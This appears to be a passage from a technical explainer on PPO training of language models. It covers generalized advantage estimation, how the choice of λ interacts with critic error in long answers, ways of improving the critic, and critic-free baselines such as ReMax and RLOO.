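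If the reward can only be 0 or 1 and the critic's predictions lie strictly between them, λ = 1 gives every token of a correct answer a positive advantage and every token of a wrong answer a negative one. A reward model's graded score can be above the critic's prediction at one token and below it at another, so even at λ = 1, some tokens in an answer can have positive advantages and others negative ones.

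### The calculation as one backward pass

Nobody needs to compute the sum separately for each token. Taking the first term out of it leaves λ times the next token's advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}.$$

A program can therefore start at the last token and work backwards:

```
next_value = 0
next_advantage = 0
for t = T, T-1, ..., 1:
    td_error     = reward[t] + next_value - value[t]
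    advantage[t] = td_error + λ * next_advantage
    target[t]    = advantage[t] + value[t]
    next_value     = value[t]
    next_advantage = advantage[t]
```

At λ = 0.95, the advantages in the example, from the last token to the first, are 0.5, then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.375, then 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.375 = 0.656, then 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.656 = 0.723. Software libraries provide this loop, such as PyTorch's *estimate_advantages*, which takes the predictions, the rewards, γ and λ, and returns the advantages and the returns. Batches also contain padding and, in conversations, text that the policy did not write. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes how NeMo RL's code skips those positions and carries the running totals across them, because treating them as tokens of the answer would create false TD errors.

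The last quantity in the loop is the critic's regression target. Training holds this target constant and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. In the example, λ = 1 makes the target 1 at all four tokens, while λ = 0.95 gives targets of 0.923, 0.956, 0.975 and 1. With λ = 0 the targets are 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 1, so the score directly corrects only the final prediction, and each earlier prediction moves towards the one after it. Schulman and colleagues used λ = 1 for their targets and noticed no difference in performance with bootstrapped targets, though their robots received rewards at every step.

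The program has to compute the advantages before it updates the critic. Schulman and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where the critic first fits the batch so closely that every TD error becomes zero, the policy gradient is also zero. NVIDIA's code trains the critic before the policy, but this is harmless because the code has already computed the advantages from the critic's old predictions.

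The KL penalty is included in the per-token rewards. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives the second token 1.65 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, so the token's reward is −0.05 and its TD error falls from 0.3 to 0.25. With λ = 0.95, the second token's advantage drops from 0.656 to 0.606 and the first token's from 0.723 to 0.676. The third and fourth tokens' advantages don't change, because the penalty came before them. The penalty affects the advantages only to the extent that the critic doesn't predict it. If the critic learns to predict it, its predictions before each of the first two tokens fall by 0.05 and the advantages return to their old values.

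### With a perfect critic, any λ is unbiased

The next state is certain once the policy has chosen a token, so if the critic's predictions equal the true values, the TD error is exactly the token's advantage. A robot's next state can also depend on chance, so Schulman and colleagues could show only that the TD error equals the advantage on average. *VinePPO* (2024) uses the exact equality for language models, and *TPPO* (2026) applies it to tasks with checkable answers, where a token's advantage is how much it changes the probability of eventual success.

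When λ is above 0, GAE adds the TD errors of later tokens. With a perfect critic, these errors are the later tokens' true advantages, which average zero over the policy's choices. Adding them therefore doesn't change the expected estimate, whatever their weights. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states the same result for the policy gradient. The extra terms only add noise, so λ = 0 would be the best choice with a perfect critic.

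The answers about Australia's capital show how λ affects the noise in a token's estimated advantage. "The" has a true advantage of zero, and a perfect critic would predict 1 before every token of "The capital is Canberra" and of the Sydney version. With λ = 0, "The" always gets an advantage of zero. With λ = 0.95, it gets +1.71 when the answer ends in "Canberra" and −2.57 when it ends in "Sydney". With λ = 1, it gets +2 or −3. The mean is zero in all three cases, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.10 to 2.45.

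In a longer answer, λ = 0.95 removes far more of the noise. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) write the variance of the estimate as a sum in which the TD error $l$ tokens ahead has weight $\lambda^{2l}$, plus terms for correlations between TD errors. Those correlations are zero when the critic is perfect. If they are zero and the TD errors at the 499 tokens after the first have equal variance, λ = 0.95 passes on to the first token about 2% of the variance that λ = 1 would.

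Schulman and colleagues interpret generalized advantage estimation as reshaping the rewards. The critic moves a token's delayed effect on the score forward to the step where the policy chooses that token, and λ then reduces the weight of whatever arrives later. A perfect critic would move the entire effect, so λ would reduce only noise, but a real critic leaves some of the effect to arrive late, and λ reduces that too.

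### How critic error enters as λ falls

Let $e(s)=\hat V(s)-V(s)$ be the critic's error. Each TD error then differs from the true advantage by $e(s_{t+1})-e(s_t)$. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), which is not about language models, gives the bias of a modified GAE as a weighted sum of such differences. For plain GAE the sum is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l+1})-e(s_{t+l})\big].$$

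Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l})\big].$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as part of the baseline and does not bias the gradient. The errors in the sum belong to states after the token and can depend on it, so they bias the gradient. These errors are multiplied by $1-\lambda$, which is zero at λ = 1 and grows as λ falls.

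In the four-token example, suppose the true value before the third token is 0.4, so the prediction of 0.6 is 0.2 too high. Suppose the other predictions are correct. This error changes the estimated advantages as follows.

| Token | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.0095 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third token's advantage is 0.2 too low at every λ, but any other token the policy could have written there would have the same error, so the error doesn't favor one token over another. The error in the second token's advantage is harmful because it rewards the policy for moving into a state that the critic overrates. This excess is one-twentieth as large at λ = 0.95 as at λ = 0.

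Errors that persist over many tokens are diluted much less. If the critic overrates the next 20 states by 0.2 each, the surplus at λ = 0.95 is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) = 0.128, or 64% of the error. Even a constant error can matter, because it disappears when the answer ends. Suppose the critic overrates every unfinished answer by 0.1. A token that ends the answer then gets no surplus, while a token with 100 more to follow gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) = 0.099. Training would favour continuing over stopping even if continuing did not raise the score. If the critic underrated unfinished answers, training would favour stopping.

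Waiting longer before bootstrapping does not always reduce bias. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the bias of a $k$-step estimate as the critic's discounted error $k$ steps ahead minus its current error, and argues that discounting shrinks the bias as $k$ grows. Schulman and colleagues make a similar argument. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, so a larger $k$ helps only if the critic is more accurate later in the answer, or if the estimate reaches the end, where there is nothing left to predict.

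Yuan and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. Their derivation correctly drops the value function's prediction before the token, but the predictions after it remain in the $k$-step returns, so the conclusion holds only when λ = 1 or the critic is perfect. In all other cases, it conflicts with Schulman and colleagues' analysis.

### What happens in long answers

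The score enters the calculation only through the last TD error, which is the score minus the critic's final prediction (plus any KL penalty on the last token). The advantage of token $t$ includes that error with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, so for a fixed λ below 1, the weight at the first token falls exponentially as answers get longer.

| λ | First token's weight, 50-token answer | 500 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
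|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.081 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.0066 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, the weight on a TD error halves with every 13.5 tokens of distance. In the 500-token answer, the score's direct contribution to the first token's advantage is so small that adding it to an advantage of 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic would change nothing. About 95% of the total weight falls on the first 60 TD errors, none of which includes the score. This does little harm if the critic is good, because its predictions already reflect how the opening tokens affect the expected score. If the critic is poor, its errors distort the opening tokens' advantages, and the score of that answer cannot correct them.

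The score can still reach the early tokens indirectly, through a critic trained on many answers. But if the critic's targets also use λ = 0.95, its predictions for early tokens are trained mainly toward its predictions a few dozen tokens later, which may still be wrong. Yuan and colleagues argue for λ = 1 in the critic's targets for this reason. Some recipes use λ = 1 there but compute the advantages with a smaller λ, or one that depends on the length of the answer.

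### Where the usual value of 0.95 comes from

Lambert describes λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, and NVIDIA's code uses it too. Yuan and colleagues trace this choice to work on simulated robots and Atari games. In Schulman and colleagues' tests, the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart (averaged over 21 runs) and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a two-legged robot learning to run (averaged over nine). For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. Schulman and colleagues also found that λ = 0 caused too much bias.

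Those robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, so each return included the noise of many rewards, and an action's effects often showed up within a few steps. A language model's answer gets a single score, possibly hundreds of tokens after the choice that decided it. These differences weaken the case for using the robots' λ for text.

Two experiments from 2026 tested values of λ closer to 1, both with verifiable rewards. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full marks. They used a variant of PPO that limits the change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio. Training was stable with λ = 1 but became unstable with λ = 0.99. Restricting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards,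 0 to 1, made training at 0.99 stable again, which suggests that critic error caused the instability.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on reasoning puzzles, with prompt and answer together limited to 8,192 tokens. They chose the lower value so that the first token of the longest answers would still receive 40% of the final signal. Rewards were clearly higher with the lower value for both kinds of critic they tried, although they had only two runs per setting. They also note that several earlier comparisons, including a 2024 sweep over λ in RLHF, compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values and could have missed this narrow range.

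The formulas for bias and decay also apply to reward models. But the best λ depends on how wrong the critic is, and a critic that predicts graded scores may err differently from one that predicts the chance of a correct answer. λ would have to be about 0.997 for the first token of a 300-token answer to keep the same 40%, and an RLHF experiment that tested only 0.95 and 1 would miss that value.

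## How accurate is the critic, and how can it be improved?

Critics for language models often start with estimates far from the true values, and some stay inaccurate for the whole run. Researchers have improved them by training the critic before the policy, by using actual scores as its targets, and by making its prediction task easier. Nearly all the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, and one of the most effective methods requires a known correct answer.

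### How the critic learns

The critic is a language model whose last layer outputs one number at each position instead of probabilities for the next token. Each output depends only on the text up to that position, so one pass over a finished answer gives a prediction for every token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes.

Many PPO programs clip the critic's squared-error loss, so that a prediction can move only a limited distance on each batch. The usual form is

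$$L=\max\Big(\big(\hat V-R\big)^2,\;\big(\text{clip}(\hat V,\,\hat V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\,\hat V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)-R\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update and $R$ is the target. Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. If a few steps raise the prediction to 0.8, the plain squared error is 0.04, but the clipped version uses 0.7 and gives 0.09. The maximum is 0.09, which no longer depends on the prediction, so the gradient is zero.

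In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They set this ε to 0.2 and gave the critic's loss a weight of 0.1. An ε of 0.2 is a fifth of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1, but a reward model's scores can span more than ten points, so 0.2 can be less than 2% of their range. If the limit held exactly, a critic that started six points too low would need about 30 batches to catch up. That is a small part of Huang and colleagues' runs, which lasted about 1,950 batches.

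### Why the reward model is an awkward starting point

A critic initialised from the reward model already has the right kind of output layer and has learned which qualities labellers like. Huang and colleagues also initialised their critic this way, and they cite earlier work in which doing so improved the first policy updates. However, reward-model training uses only the output at the end token, so it doesn't determine what the model should output halfway through an answer.

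Huang and colleagues printed the outputs of a 1-billion-parameter reward model along one summary. These are some of them, in order:

| Token | Output |
|---|---|
| "Be" (the first token) | −4.87 |
| "with" | −5.85 |
| "for" | −7.04 |
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| Question mark | 0.24 |
| End token | 0.65 |

A reward model's output is a valid score only at the end token. Outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative for every policy and reward model examined. A summary with no end token has no meaningful score, so the recipe gives it a fixed −1.

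A critic copied from this model would predict −4.87 after the first token of a summary that eventually scores 0.65. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty yet, the second token's advantage would be 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52, while the end token's would be 0.41. Nearly every token would seem far better than the critic predicted. At λ = 1, these errors make the gradient noisy but don't bias it, because the prediction serves only as a baseline.

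At λ = 0.95 it also creates a bias towards stopping, as any critic that underrates unfinished answers does. If the critic underrates them all by 4 points, the estimated advantage of a token with 100 more to follow is almost 4 points too low compared with that of a token that ends the answer.

Starting the critic this way did not ruin the summarisation runs. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the summaries of Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The short summaries may have helped. They had at most 53 tokens, and at that length the score still has a weight of about 7% in the first token's advantage estimate. The same start failed badly for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens.

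### Pre-training the critic

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of +1 or −1. With λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model, the answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

Nothing in the checker's scoring favoured short answers, so the researchers looked at the advantages instead. Earlier tokens tended to have more positive advantages. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's low outputs for incomplete text, which make the critic's predictions rise along the answer and produce positive TD errors that add up. They conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens, and therefore short answers. That last step needs some care, because an error shared by every token the policy could write at a given position cancels out of the average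 gradient. The difference between stopping and continuing remains, and it is enough to explain the shrinking answers.

Yuan and colleagues' first remedy is to train the critic before the policy. The frozen policy produces answers, and the critic learns to predict their actual returns, which means λ = 1. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as finding the right range of values and the slow phase as learning which tokens matter. After this pre-training, answer length no longer collapsed.

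It is less clear how long to pre-train the critic. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspected that the critic overfits beyond 100 steps, though a single drop of five points is weak evidence.

The second remedy gives the critic and the policy separate values of λ: 1 for the critic's targets, and a lower value for the policy's advantages to limit noise. The method with both remedies is called value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. These are its results on AIME with a context of about 8,000 tokens:

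| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| Critic pre-training, no separate λ | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| Critic pre-training and separate λ | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two were less than a point apart on GPQA, a set of science questions, and on Codeforces programming problems, so the gain was mostly in mathematics, the main subject of the training data.

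Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The last figure matches the table's result for "no separate λ", which suggests that both networks used λ = 1 in that run. If so, the table's gain of 12.5 points comes from lowering the policy's λ and doesn't measure the effect of raising the critic's λ.

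Qi and colleagues tested the critic's λ, again on math problems with checkable answers. They kept the policy's λ at 0.99 and raised the critic's from 0.99 to 1, which made training steadier and faster. They also found that with the critic's λ at 0.99, its explained variance (the share of the targets' variation that it predicts) quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The high explained variance was misleading because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier predictions, which are part of the targets when λ is 0.99.

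### Matching λ to the length of the answer

The ByteDance group behind VC-PPO followed it a month later with *VAPO* (2025), which sets the policy's λ from the length of each answer. The weights that GAE gives to successive TD errors are 1, λ, λ² and so on, and they add up to about 1/(1 − λ). This sum is roughly the number of tokens the estimate covers before the critic's prediction takes over. Setting it to a fixed fraction α of the answer's $T$ tokens gives

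$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

The ByteDance team used α = 0.05, or about 5% of the answer. Qi and colleagues later used α = 0.4.

| Tokens in the answer | λ with α = 0.05 | λ with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.9975 |
| 8,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9997 |

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 60% on AIME 2024 when trained with the full recipe, compared with 5% with plain PPO. Removing critic pre-training alone lowered the score to 11%, a larger drop than from removing only the separate λ (33%) or only the length-dependent λ (45%). The critic does not account for the whole gain, because the recipe has several other parts, including a looser upper clipping limit and an extra loss on correct answers.

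The formula gives limited help at the start of an answer. The final TD error, which contains the score, reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. This weight is about 8% for α = 0.4 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for α = 0.05, so with α = 0.05 the advantage estimates for the opening tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

Setting λ from the finished length may also bias the gradient, even with a perfect critic. The finished length depends on tokens written later, so λ does too, and a later TD error may no longer average to zero once λ has weighted it. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect.

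In Qi and colleagues' small test with 1,460 problems, a fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline, but training was slower. They judged the length-dependent λ with α = 0.4 the best compromise. λ = 1 worked better for the policy in other experiments on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the best value seems to depend on the critic and the rest of the training setup.

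α = 0.05 looks like a poor choice when training with a reward model. It gives a λ below the usual 0.95 for a 300-token response, and a λ of zero for a 20-token response. A larger α avoids this, and the formula does not require a checkable answer.

### A bound that ties critic error to λ

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the average squared gradient of the true objective during training. A small value means that the policy is close to a point where no slight change in its parameters would raise the expected reward. With no discounting and $T$ tokens per answer, the critic's error enters this limit with a multiplier proportional to

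$$\big(1-\lambda^{T-1}\big)^2.$$

For a 500-token answer, this factor is almost 1 at λ = 0.95, 0.99 at λ = 0.99, 0.15 at λ = 0.999, and zero at λ = 1. So in long answers, λ must be very close to 1 to give much protection from a bad critic.

A wrong critic misdirects the policy, and the critic's predictions become outdated as the policy changes. Su and colleagues prove that this feedback loop can be kept under control if the policy's learning rate is small enough compared with the critic's, and the limit is looser when λ is closer to 1. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's, and Qi and colleagues set it to ten times the policy's. The theorem doesn't show that either ratio is the right one, and training may still succeed if its condition isn't met.

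At λ = 1, the errors from reusing a batch, clipping and limited samples remain. The bound also treats gradient noise as constant, although it normally grows with λ, so the bound can't be used to find the best λ. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and the experiments use toy problems of two and eight steps. The bound's conclusion about λ still agrees with the simpler bias formula for GAE.

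### Measuring the critic, and training it as a classifier

One way to check a critic is to stop an answer partway, let the policy finish it many times, and compare the critic's prediction with the average score. With 256 continuations and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error of this average is at most about 0.03. Such tests on reasoning tasks, including VinePPO's, have found large errors. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary PPO critic's predictions scattered widely around these averages, particularly when the chance of success was intermediate.

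*Start Classifying* (2026) tests whether a different loss gives a more accurate critic. A standard critic outputs one number and is trained to minimise squared error. The alternative critic divides the range of values into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. The prediction passed to PPO is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. With three bins centred on 0, 0.5 and 1 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction would be 0.65.

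Training needs a target distribution over the bins. This target can put all the probability in the bin that contains the return (one-hot), split it between the two nearest bins (two-hot), or spread it over several neighbouring bins with a bell curve (HL-Gauss). Squared error is also valid in principle, because its ideal prediction for a 0-or-1 reward is exactly the chance of success. The choice between losses therefore depends on which gets closer to that ideal in practice.

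The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with checkable answers, using each kind of critic and keeping PPO's policy update the same. The figures are averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Critic | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot targets | 14.86% | 43.55% |
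| Two-hot targets | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss targets | 18.74% | 48.06% |

HL-Gauss also outperformed squared error with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, by 17.18% to 15.33%, and on questions that require searching for information, by 47.13% to 44.91%. There is reason to be cautious about small gaps, because the average accuracies of one-hot and two-hot targets in the table differ by 2.7 points, although the two should be nearly identical when every target is 0 or 1, as it is with λ = 1. Part of that difference may be variation between runs.

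The calibration test is more direct. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, stopped each at four positions and estimated the chance of success from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, by 19.4% compared with the squared-error critic. The largest gap between predicted and actual success rates in any group of predictions fell from 0.42 to 0.30, which is still large. The squared-error critic was especially overconfident about answers that were more likely to fail than succeed, where its Brier score was 0.296, against 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

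An overconfident critic assigns larger advantages, in absolute value, to failures than to successes. With squared error, the average advantage on AIME 2024 was −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones, while with HL-Gauss the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46. Symmetry doesn't prove that a critic is accurate, because for a perfect critic at λ = 1, the size of the average advantage for wrong answers divided by that for right answers equals the odds of success. The squared-error critic's ratio of 2.63 would therefore be correct for a policy that succeeded 72% of the time. The skew also doesn't bias the gradient at λ = 1, so a better-calibrated critic helps there mainly by reducing noise.

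### Showing the critic more than the policy sees

The critic is discarded after training, so it can be given privileged information, which is extra input that the policy doesn't see. For example, an ordinary critic judging a half-finished sudoku has to work out whether the numbers entered so far can lead to a solution, which takes much of the work of solving the puzzle. A critic with privileged information could check those numbers against the completed grid. Wei and colleagues gave their critic a reference solution.

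With λ = 1, the policy gradient stays unbiased if the critic's extra information is independent of the current token given the text so far, which is the usual condition for a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a fixed reference answer meets this condition. Other answers sampled separately for the same prompt also meet it, as do their scores. Later tokens of the same answer, its score and any feedback on it do not, because the current token may have influenced them.

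When λ is below 1, that condition is not enough, because errors in the critic's later predictions can bias the gradient whether or not the critic has privileged information.

Giving the critic a reference answer makes the value of a partial answer easier for a real network to learn. It doesn't change the true value, because the prompt already determines the correct answer, so a perfect critic would be just as accurate without the reference.

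Venkatraman and colleagues compared an ordinary critic, a privileged critic and a plain average over several answers. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on tasks a program could check, with λ = 1 and two or three runs per setting. Training with the privileged critic produced the highest reward in all four settings. Its lead was largest on sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid, and smallest on a mixture of reasoning puzzles with eight answers per prompt.

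On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the privileged critic was given only the policy's three other answers and their scores. It beat both the ordinary critic and the plain average, and the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average. All the critics started from a copy of the policy with a random output layer and had only 20 steps of pre-training, so an ordinary critic with better initialization or more pre-training might have closed some of the gap.

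Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the reference answers sped up training on about 40,300 mathematics problems and raised accuracy on AIME 2025. Full official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had them. On the smaller set of 1,460 problems, the policy again learned faster, but it also overfit sooner, and its AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then fell.

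Another approach is to rely on the critic only as far as it has earned it. Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER method uses the baseline

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}}+\rho\,\hat V(s_t),$$

where $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is the average score of the other answers to the prompt. The weight ρ starts at zero, and after each batch the program moves it towards the value that would have predicted the returns best. The new weight applies only from the next batch, because fitting it to the current answers' own scores would bias the gradient.

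TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but trailed the plain average on sudoku. Oddly, ρ settled at its highest value on sudoku, where the ordinary critic had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that bad predictions early in the run had set the policy back, and that the critic would have been useful later. This would also explain why pre-training matters so much.

### Smaller critics and steadier training

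A critic as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and compute, and may not be necessary. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with much smaller critics on 5,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. A single critic of 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single critic of 1.7 billion parameters failed, but one of 4 billion worked.

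Averaging the predictions of two small critics removed hardly any error at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so their predictions were almost identical. Liu and colleagues then split the answers to each prompt between the two, so that each critic still saw every prompt but learned from different answers. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Adding more critics brought no comparable gain, but making the critics larger continued to help.

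The 14-billion-parameter policy scored about three points higher when trained with two 4-billion-parameter critics than with GRPO. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. The full method also skips policy updates at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most and changes the entropy bonus, so better predictions alone don't explain the accuracy gain.

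Liu and colleagues also tried using the lower of the two predictions, a standard remedy for overestimation elsewhere in reinforcement learning. This worked less well than averaging them, and they infer that overestimation is not a major problem for language models. The overconfident critic in *Start Classifying* is a counterexample, at least for answers that are likely to fail.

Some researchers have instead spent more computation on each prediction. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. In tests with PPO, this critic eventually outperformed the usual kind, which outputs only a number.

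*EasyPPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary critic but changes how it is trained. It traces part of the instability to returns that are much noisier in some places than in others. With squared error, returns with a standard deviation of 2 add 16 times as much noise to the critic's squared gradient as returns with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noisiest answers can therefore outweigh the rest, so *EasyPPO* rescales the loss to prevent this. Some programs also leave answers that run past the length limit out of training altogether, whereas *EasyPPO* leaves them out of the policy's update but still trains the critic on them.

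### Which remedies work with a reward model?

Reference answers and solved grids are available only for tasks with a known solution, so that remedy does not transfer directly to preference training. A human-written summary could replace the reference and would meet the condition for an unbiased gradient, but it would be much less useful for predicting the score, because two very different summaries can both be good. The policy's other answers and their scores are more promising, since any reward model can provide the scores. TETHER also requires only these answers and scores.

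Critic pre-training needs only answers and their scores, not a known correct answer. PPO-max, an RLHF recipe from 2023, already includes it. Separate values of λ, length-dependent λ and small critics don't need a known correct answer either, although their benefits may be smaller for answers of a few hundred tokens.

Bins and bounded outputs need a known range. With rewards of 0 and 1, Qi and colleagues could keep every prediction inside the range by computing it as

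$$\hat V=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(z),$$

where $z$ is the network's raw output. A reward model has no such natural limits. Averaged over four training runs, the lowest and highest scores that Huang and colleagues' reward models gave to held-out summaries were −5.5 and 8.3 for the smallest model and −3.0 and 11.8 for the largest. PPO then pushes the policy towards higher scores than these, and KL penalties can lower the return by any amount. One could clip the scores or leave generous margins, but a limit that is too tight would hide real differences between good answers.

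Qi and colleagues ran the test closest to training with a reward model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, and a second language model judged each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Bounding the critic's predictions and leaving advantages at their original scale made training faster than using a conventional critic or averages over several answers, though the averages eventually caught up. Showing the rubric to the critic made its predictions more accurate but did not raise the policy's reward. They suggest that the task may have been too easy for the extra accuracy to matter.

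## Can several sampled answers replace the critic?

Training can do without a critic by using the scores of other answers to the same prompt as a baseline. With reward models and answers of up to a few hundred tokens, these methods have matched or beaten PPO with roughly half the memory. The best-known comparison, from 2024, shows a much larger lead over PPO, but its PPO runs went so badly that they are a poor guide to the real difference.

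### Four baselines without a critic

The four methods below give every token of an answer the same advantage. They differ mainly in what they subtract from the answer's score.

REINFORCE with a moving average subtracts the average of past rewards. Williams's version gives recent rewards more weight, whereas Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used the plain average over all $S$ training steps so far:

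$$b_{\text{MA}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x^s,y^s).$$

Using the average of all rewards so far in the run as the baseline requires only one answer per prompt and no extra model. But this baseline is the same for every prompt, and it lags behind the policy. If the average reward rises steadily from 0 to 4 over a run, the baseline is only 2 at the end.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, subtract the score of the greedy answer $\hat y$, which the policy writes if it takes the most probable token at every step:

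$$\hat A=r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y).$$

For each prompt, ReMax generates one sampled answer and one greedy answer, scores both, and trains only on the sampled one, after subtracting the greedy answer's score from its score. The greedy answer depends on the prompt and the current weights but not on the sampled answer, so the gradient stays unbiased. The subtraction also cancels any offset that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons determine a unique reward function only once the reward of some reference action is fixed. ReMax in effect uses the greedy answer as that reference and sets its score to zero.

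However, the greedy answer's score can be far from the average score. For the question about Australia's capital, the greedy answer is "Canberra", which scores 3, while the value is 1. With 3 as the baseline, "Canberra" gets an advantage of 0 and "Sydney" gets −5. The gradient is still correct on average, but its variance for Canberra's logit is 2.16, compared with 0.24 when the value is the baseline.

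Li and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, the greedy baseline gives less variance than no baseline if the scores are positive and the better answer has a probability of at most one half. Without positive scores, the baseline can increase the variance. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4, the greedy baseline would be −2 and would raise the variance from 0.24 to 2.16. Adding 10 to both scores would make them positive, and the greedy baseline would then lower the variance from 29.04 to 2.16.

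REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

Writing $\bar R$ for the average of all $k$ scores, the other scores add up to $k\bar R-R_i$. Therefore

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{k\bar R-R_i}{k-1}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i-\bar R).$$

Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1, so the centred scores are 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives advantages of 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67. The factor exactly undoes the shrinkage caused by including each answer's own score in its baseline.

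With $k=2$, each answer's advantage is its score minus the other's. Training raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer and lowers that of the other, with a strength proportional to the difference in scores. Ahmadian and colleagues note that this is a contrastive loss weighted by the score difference. That difference is the quantity the Bradley–Terry model learned from labellers.

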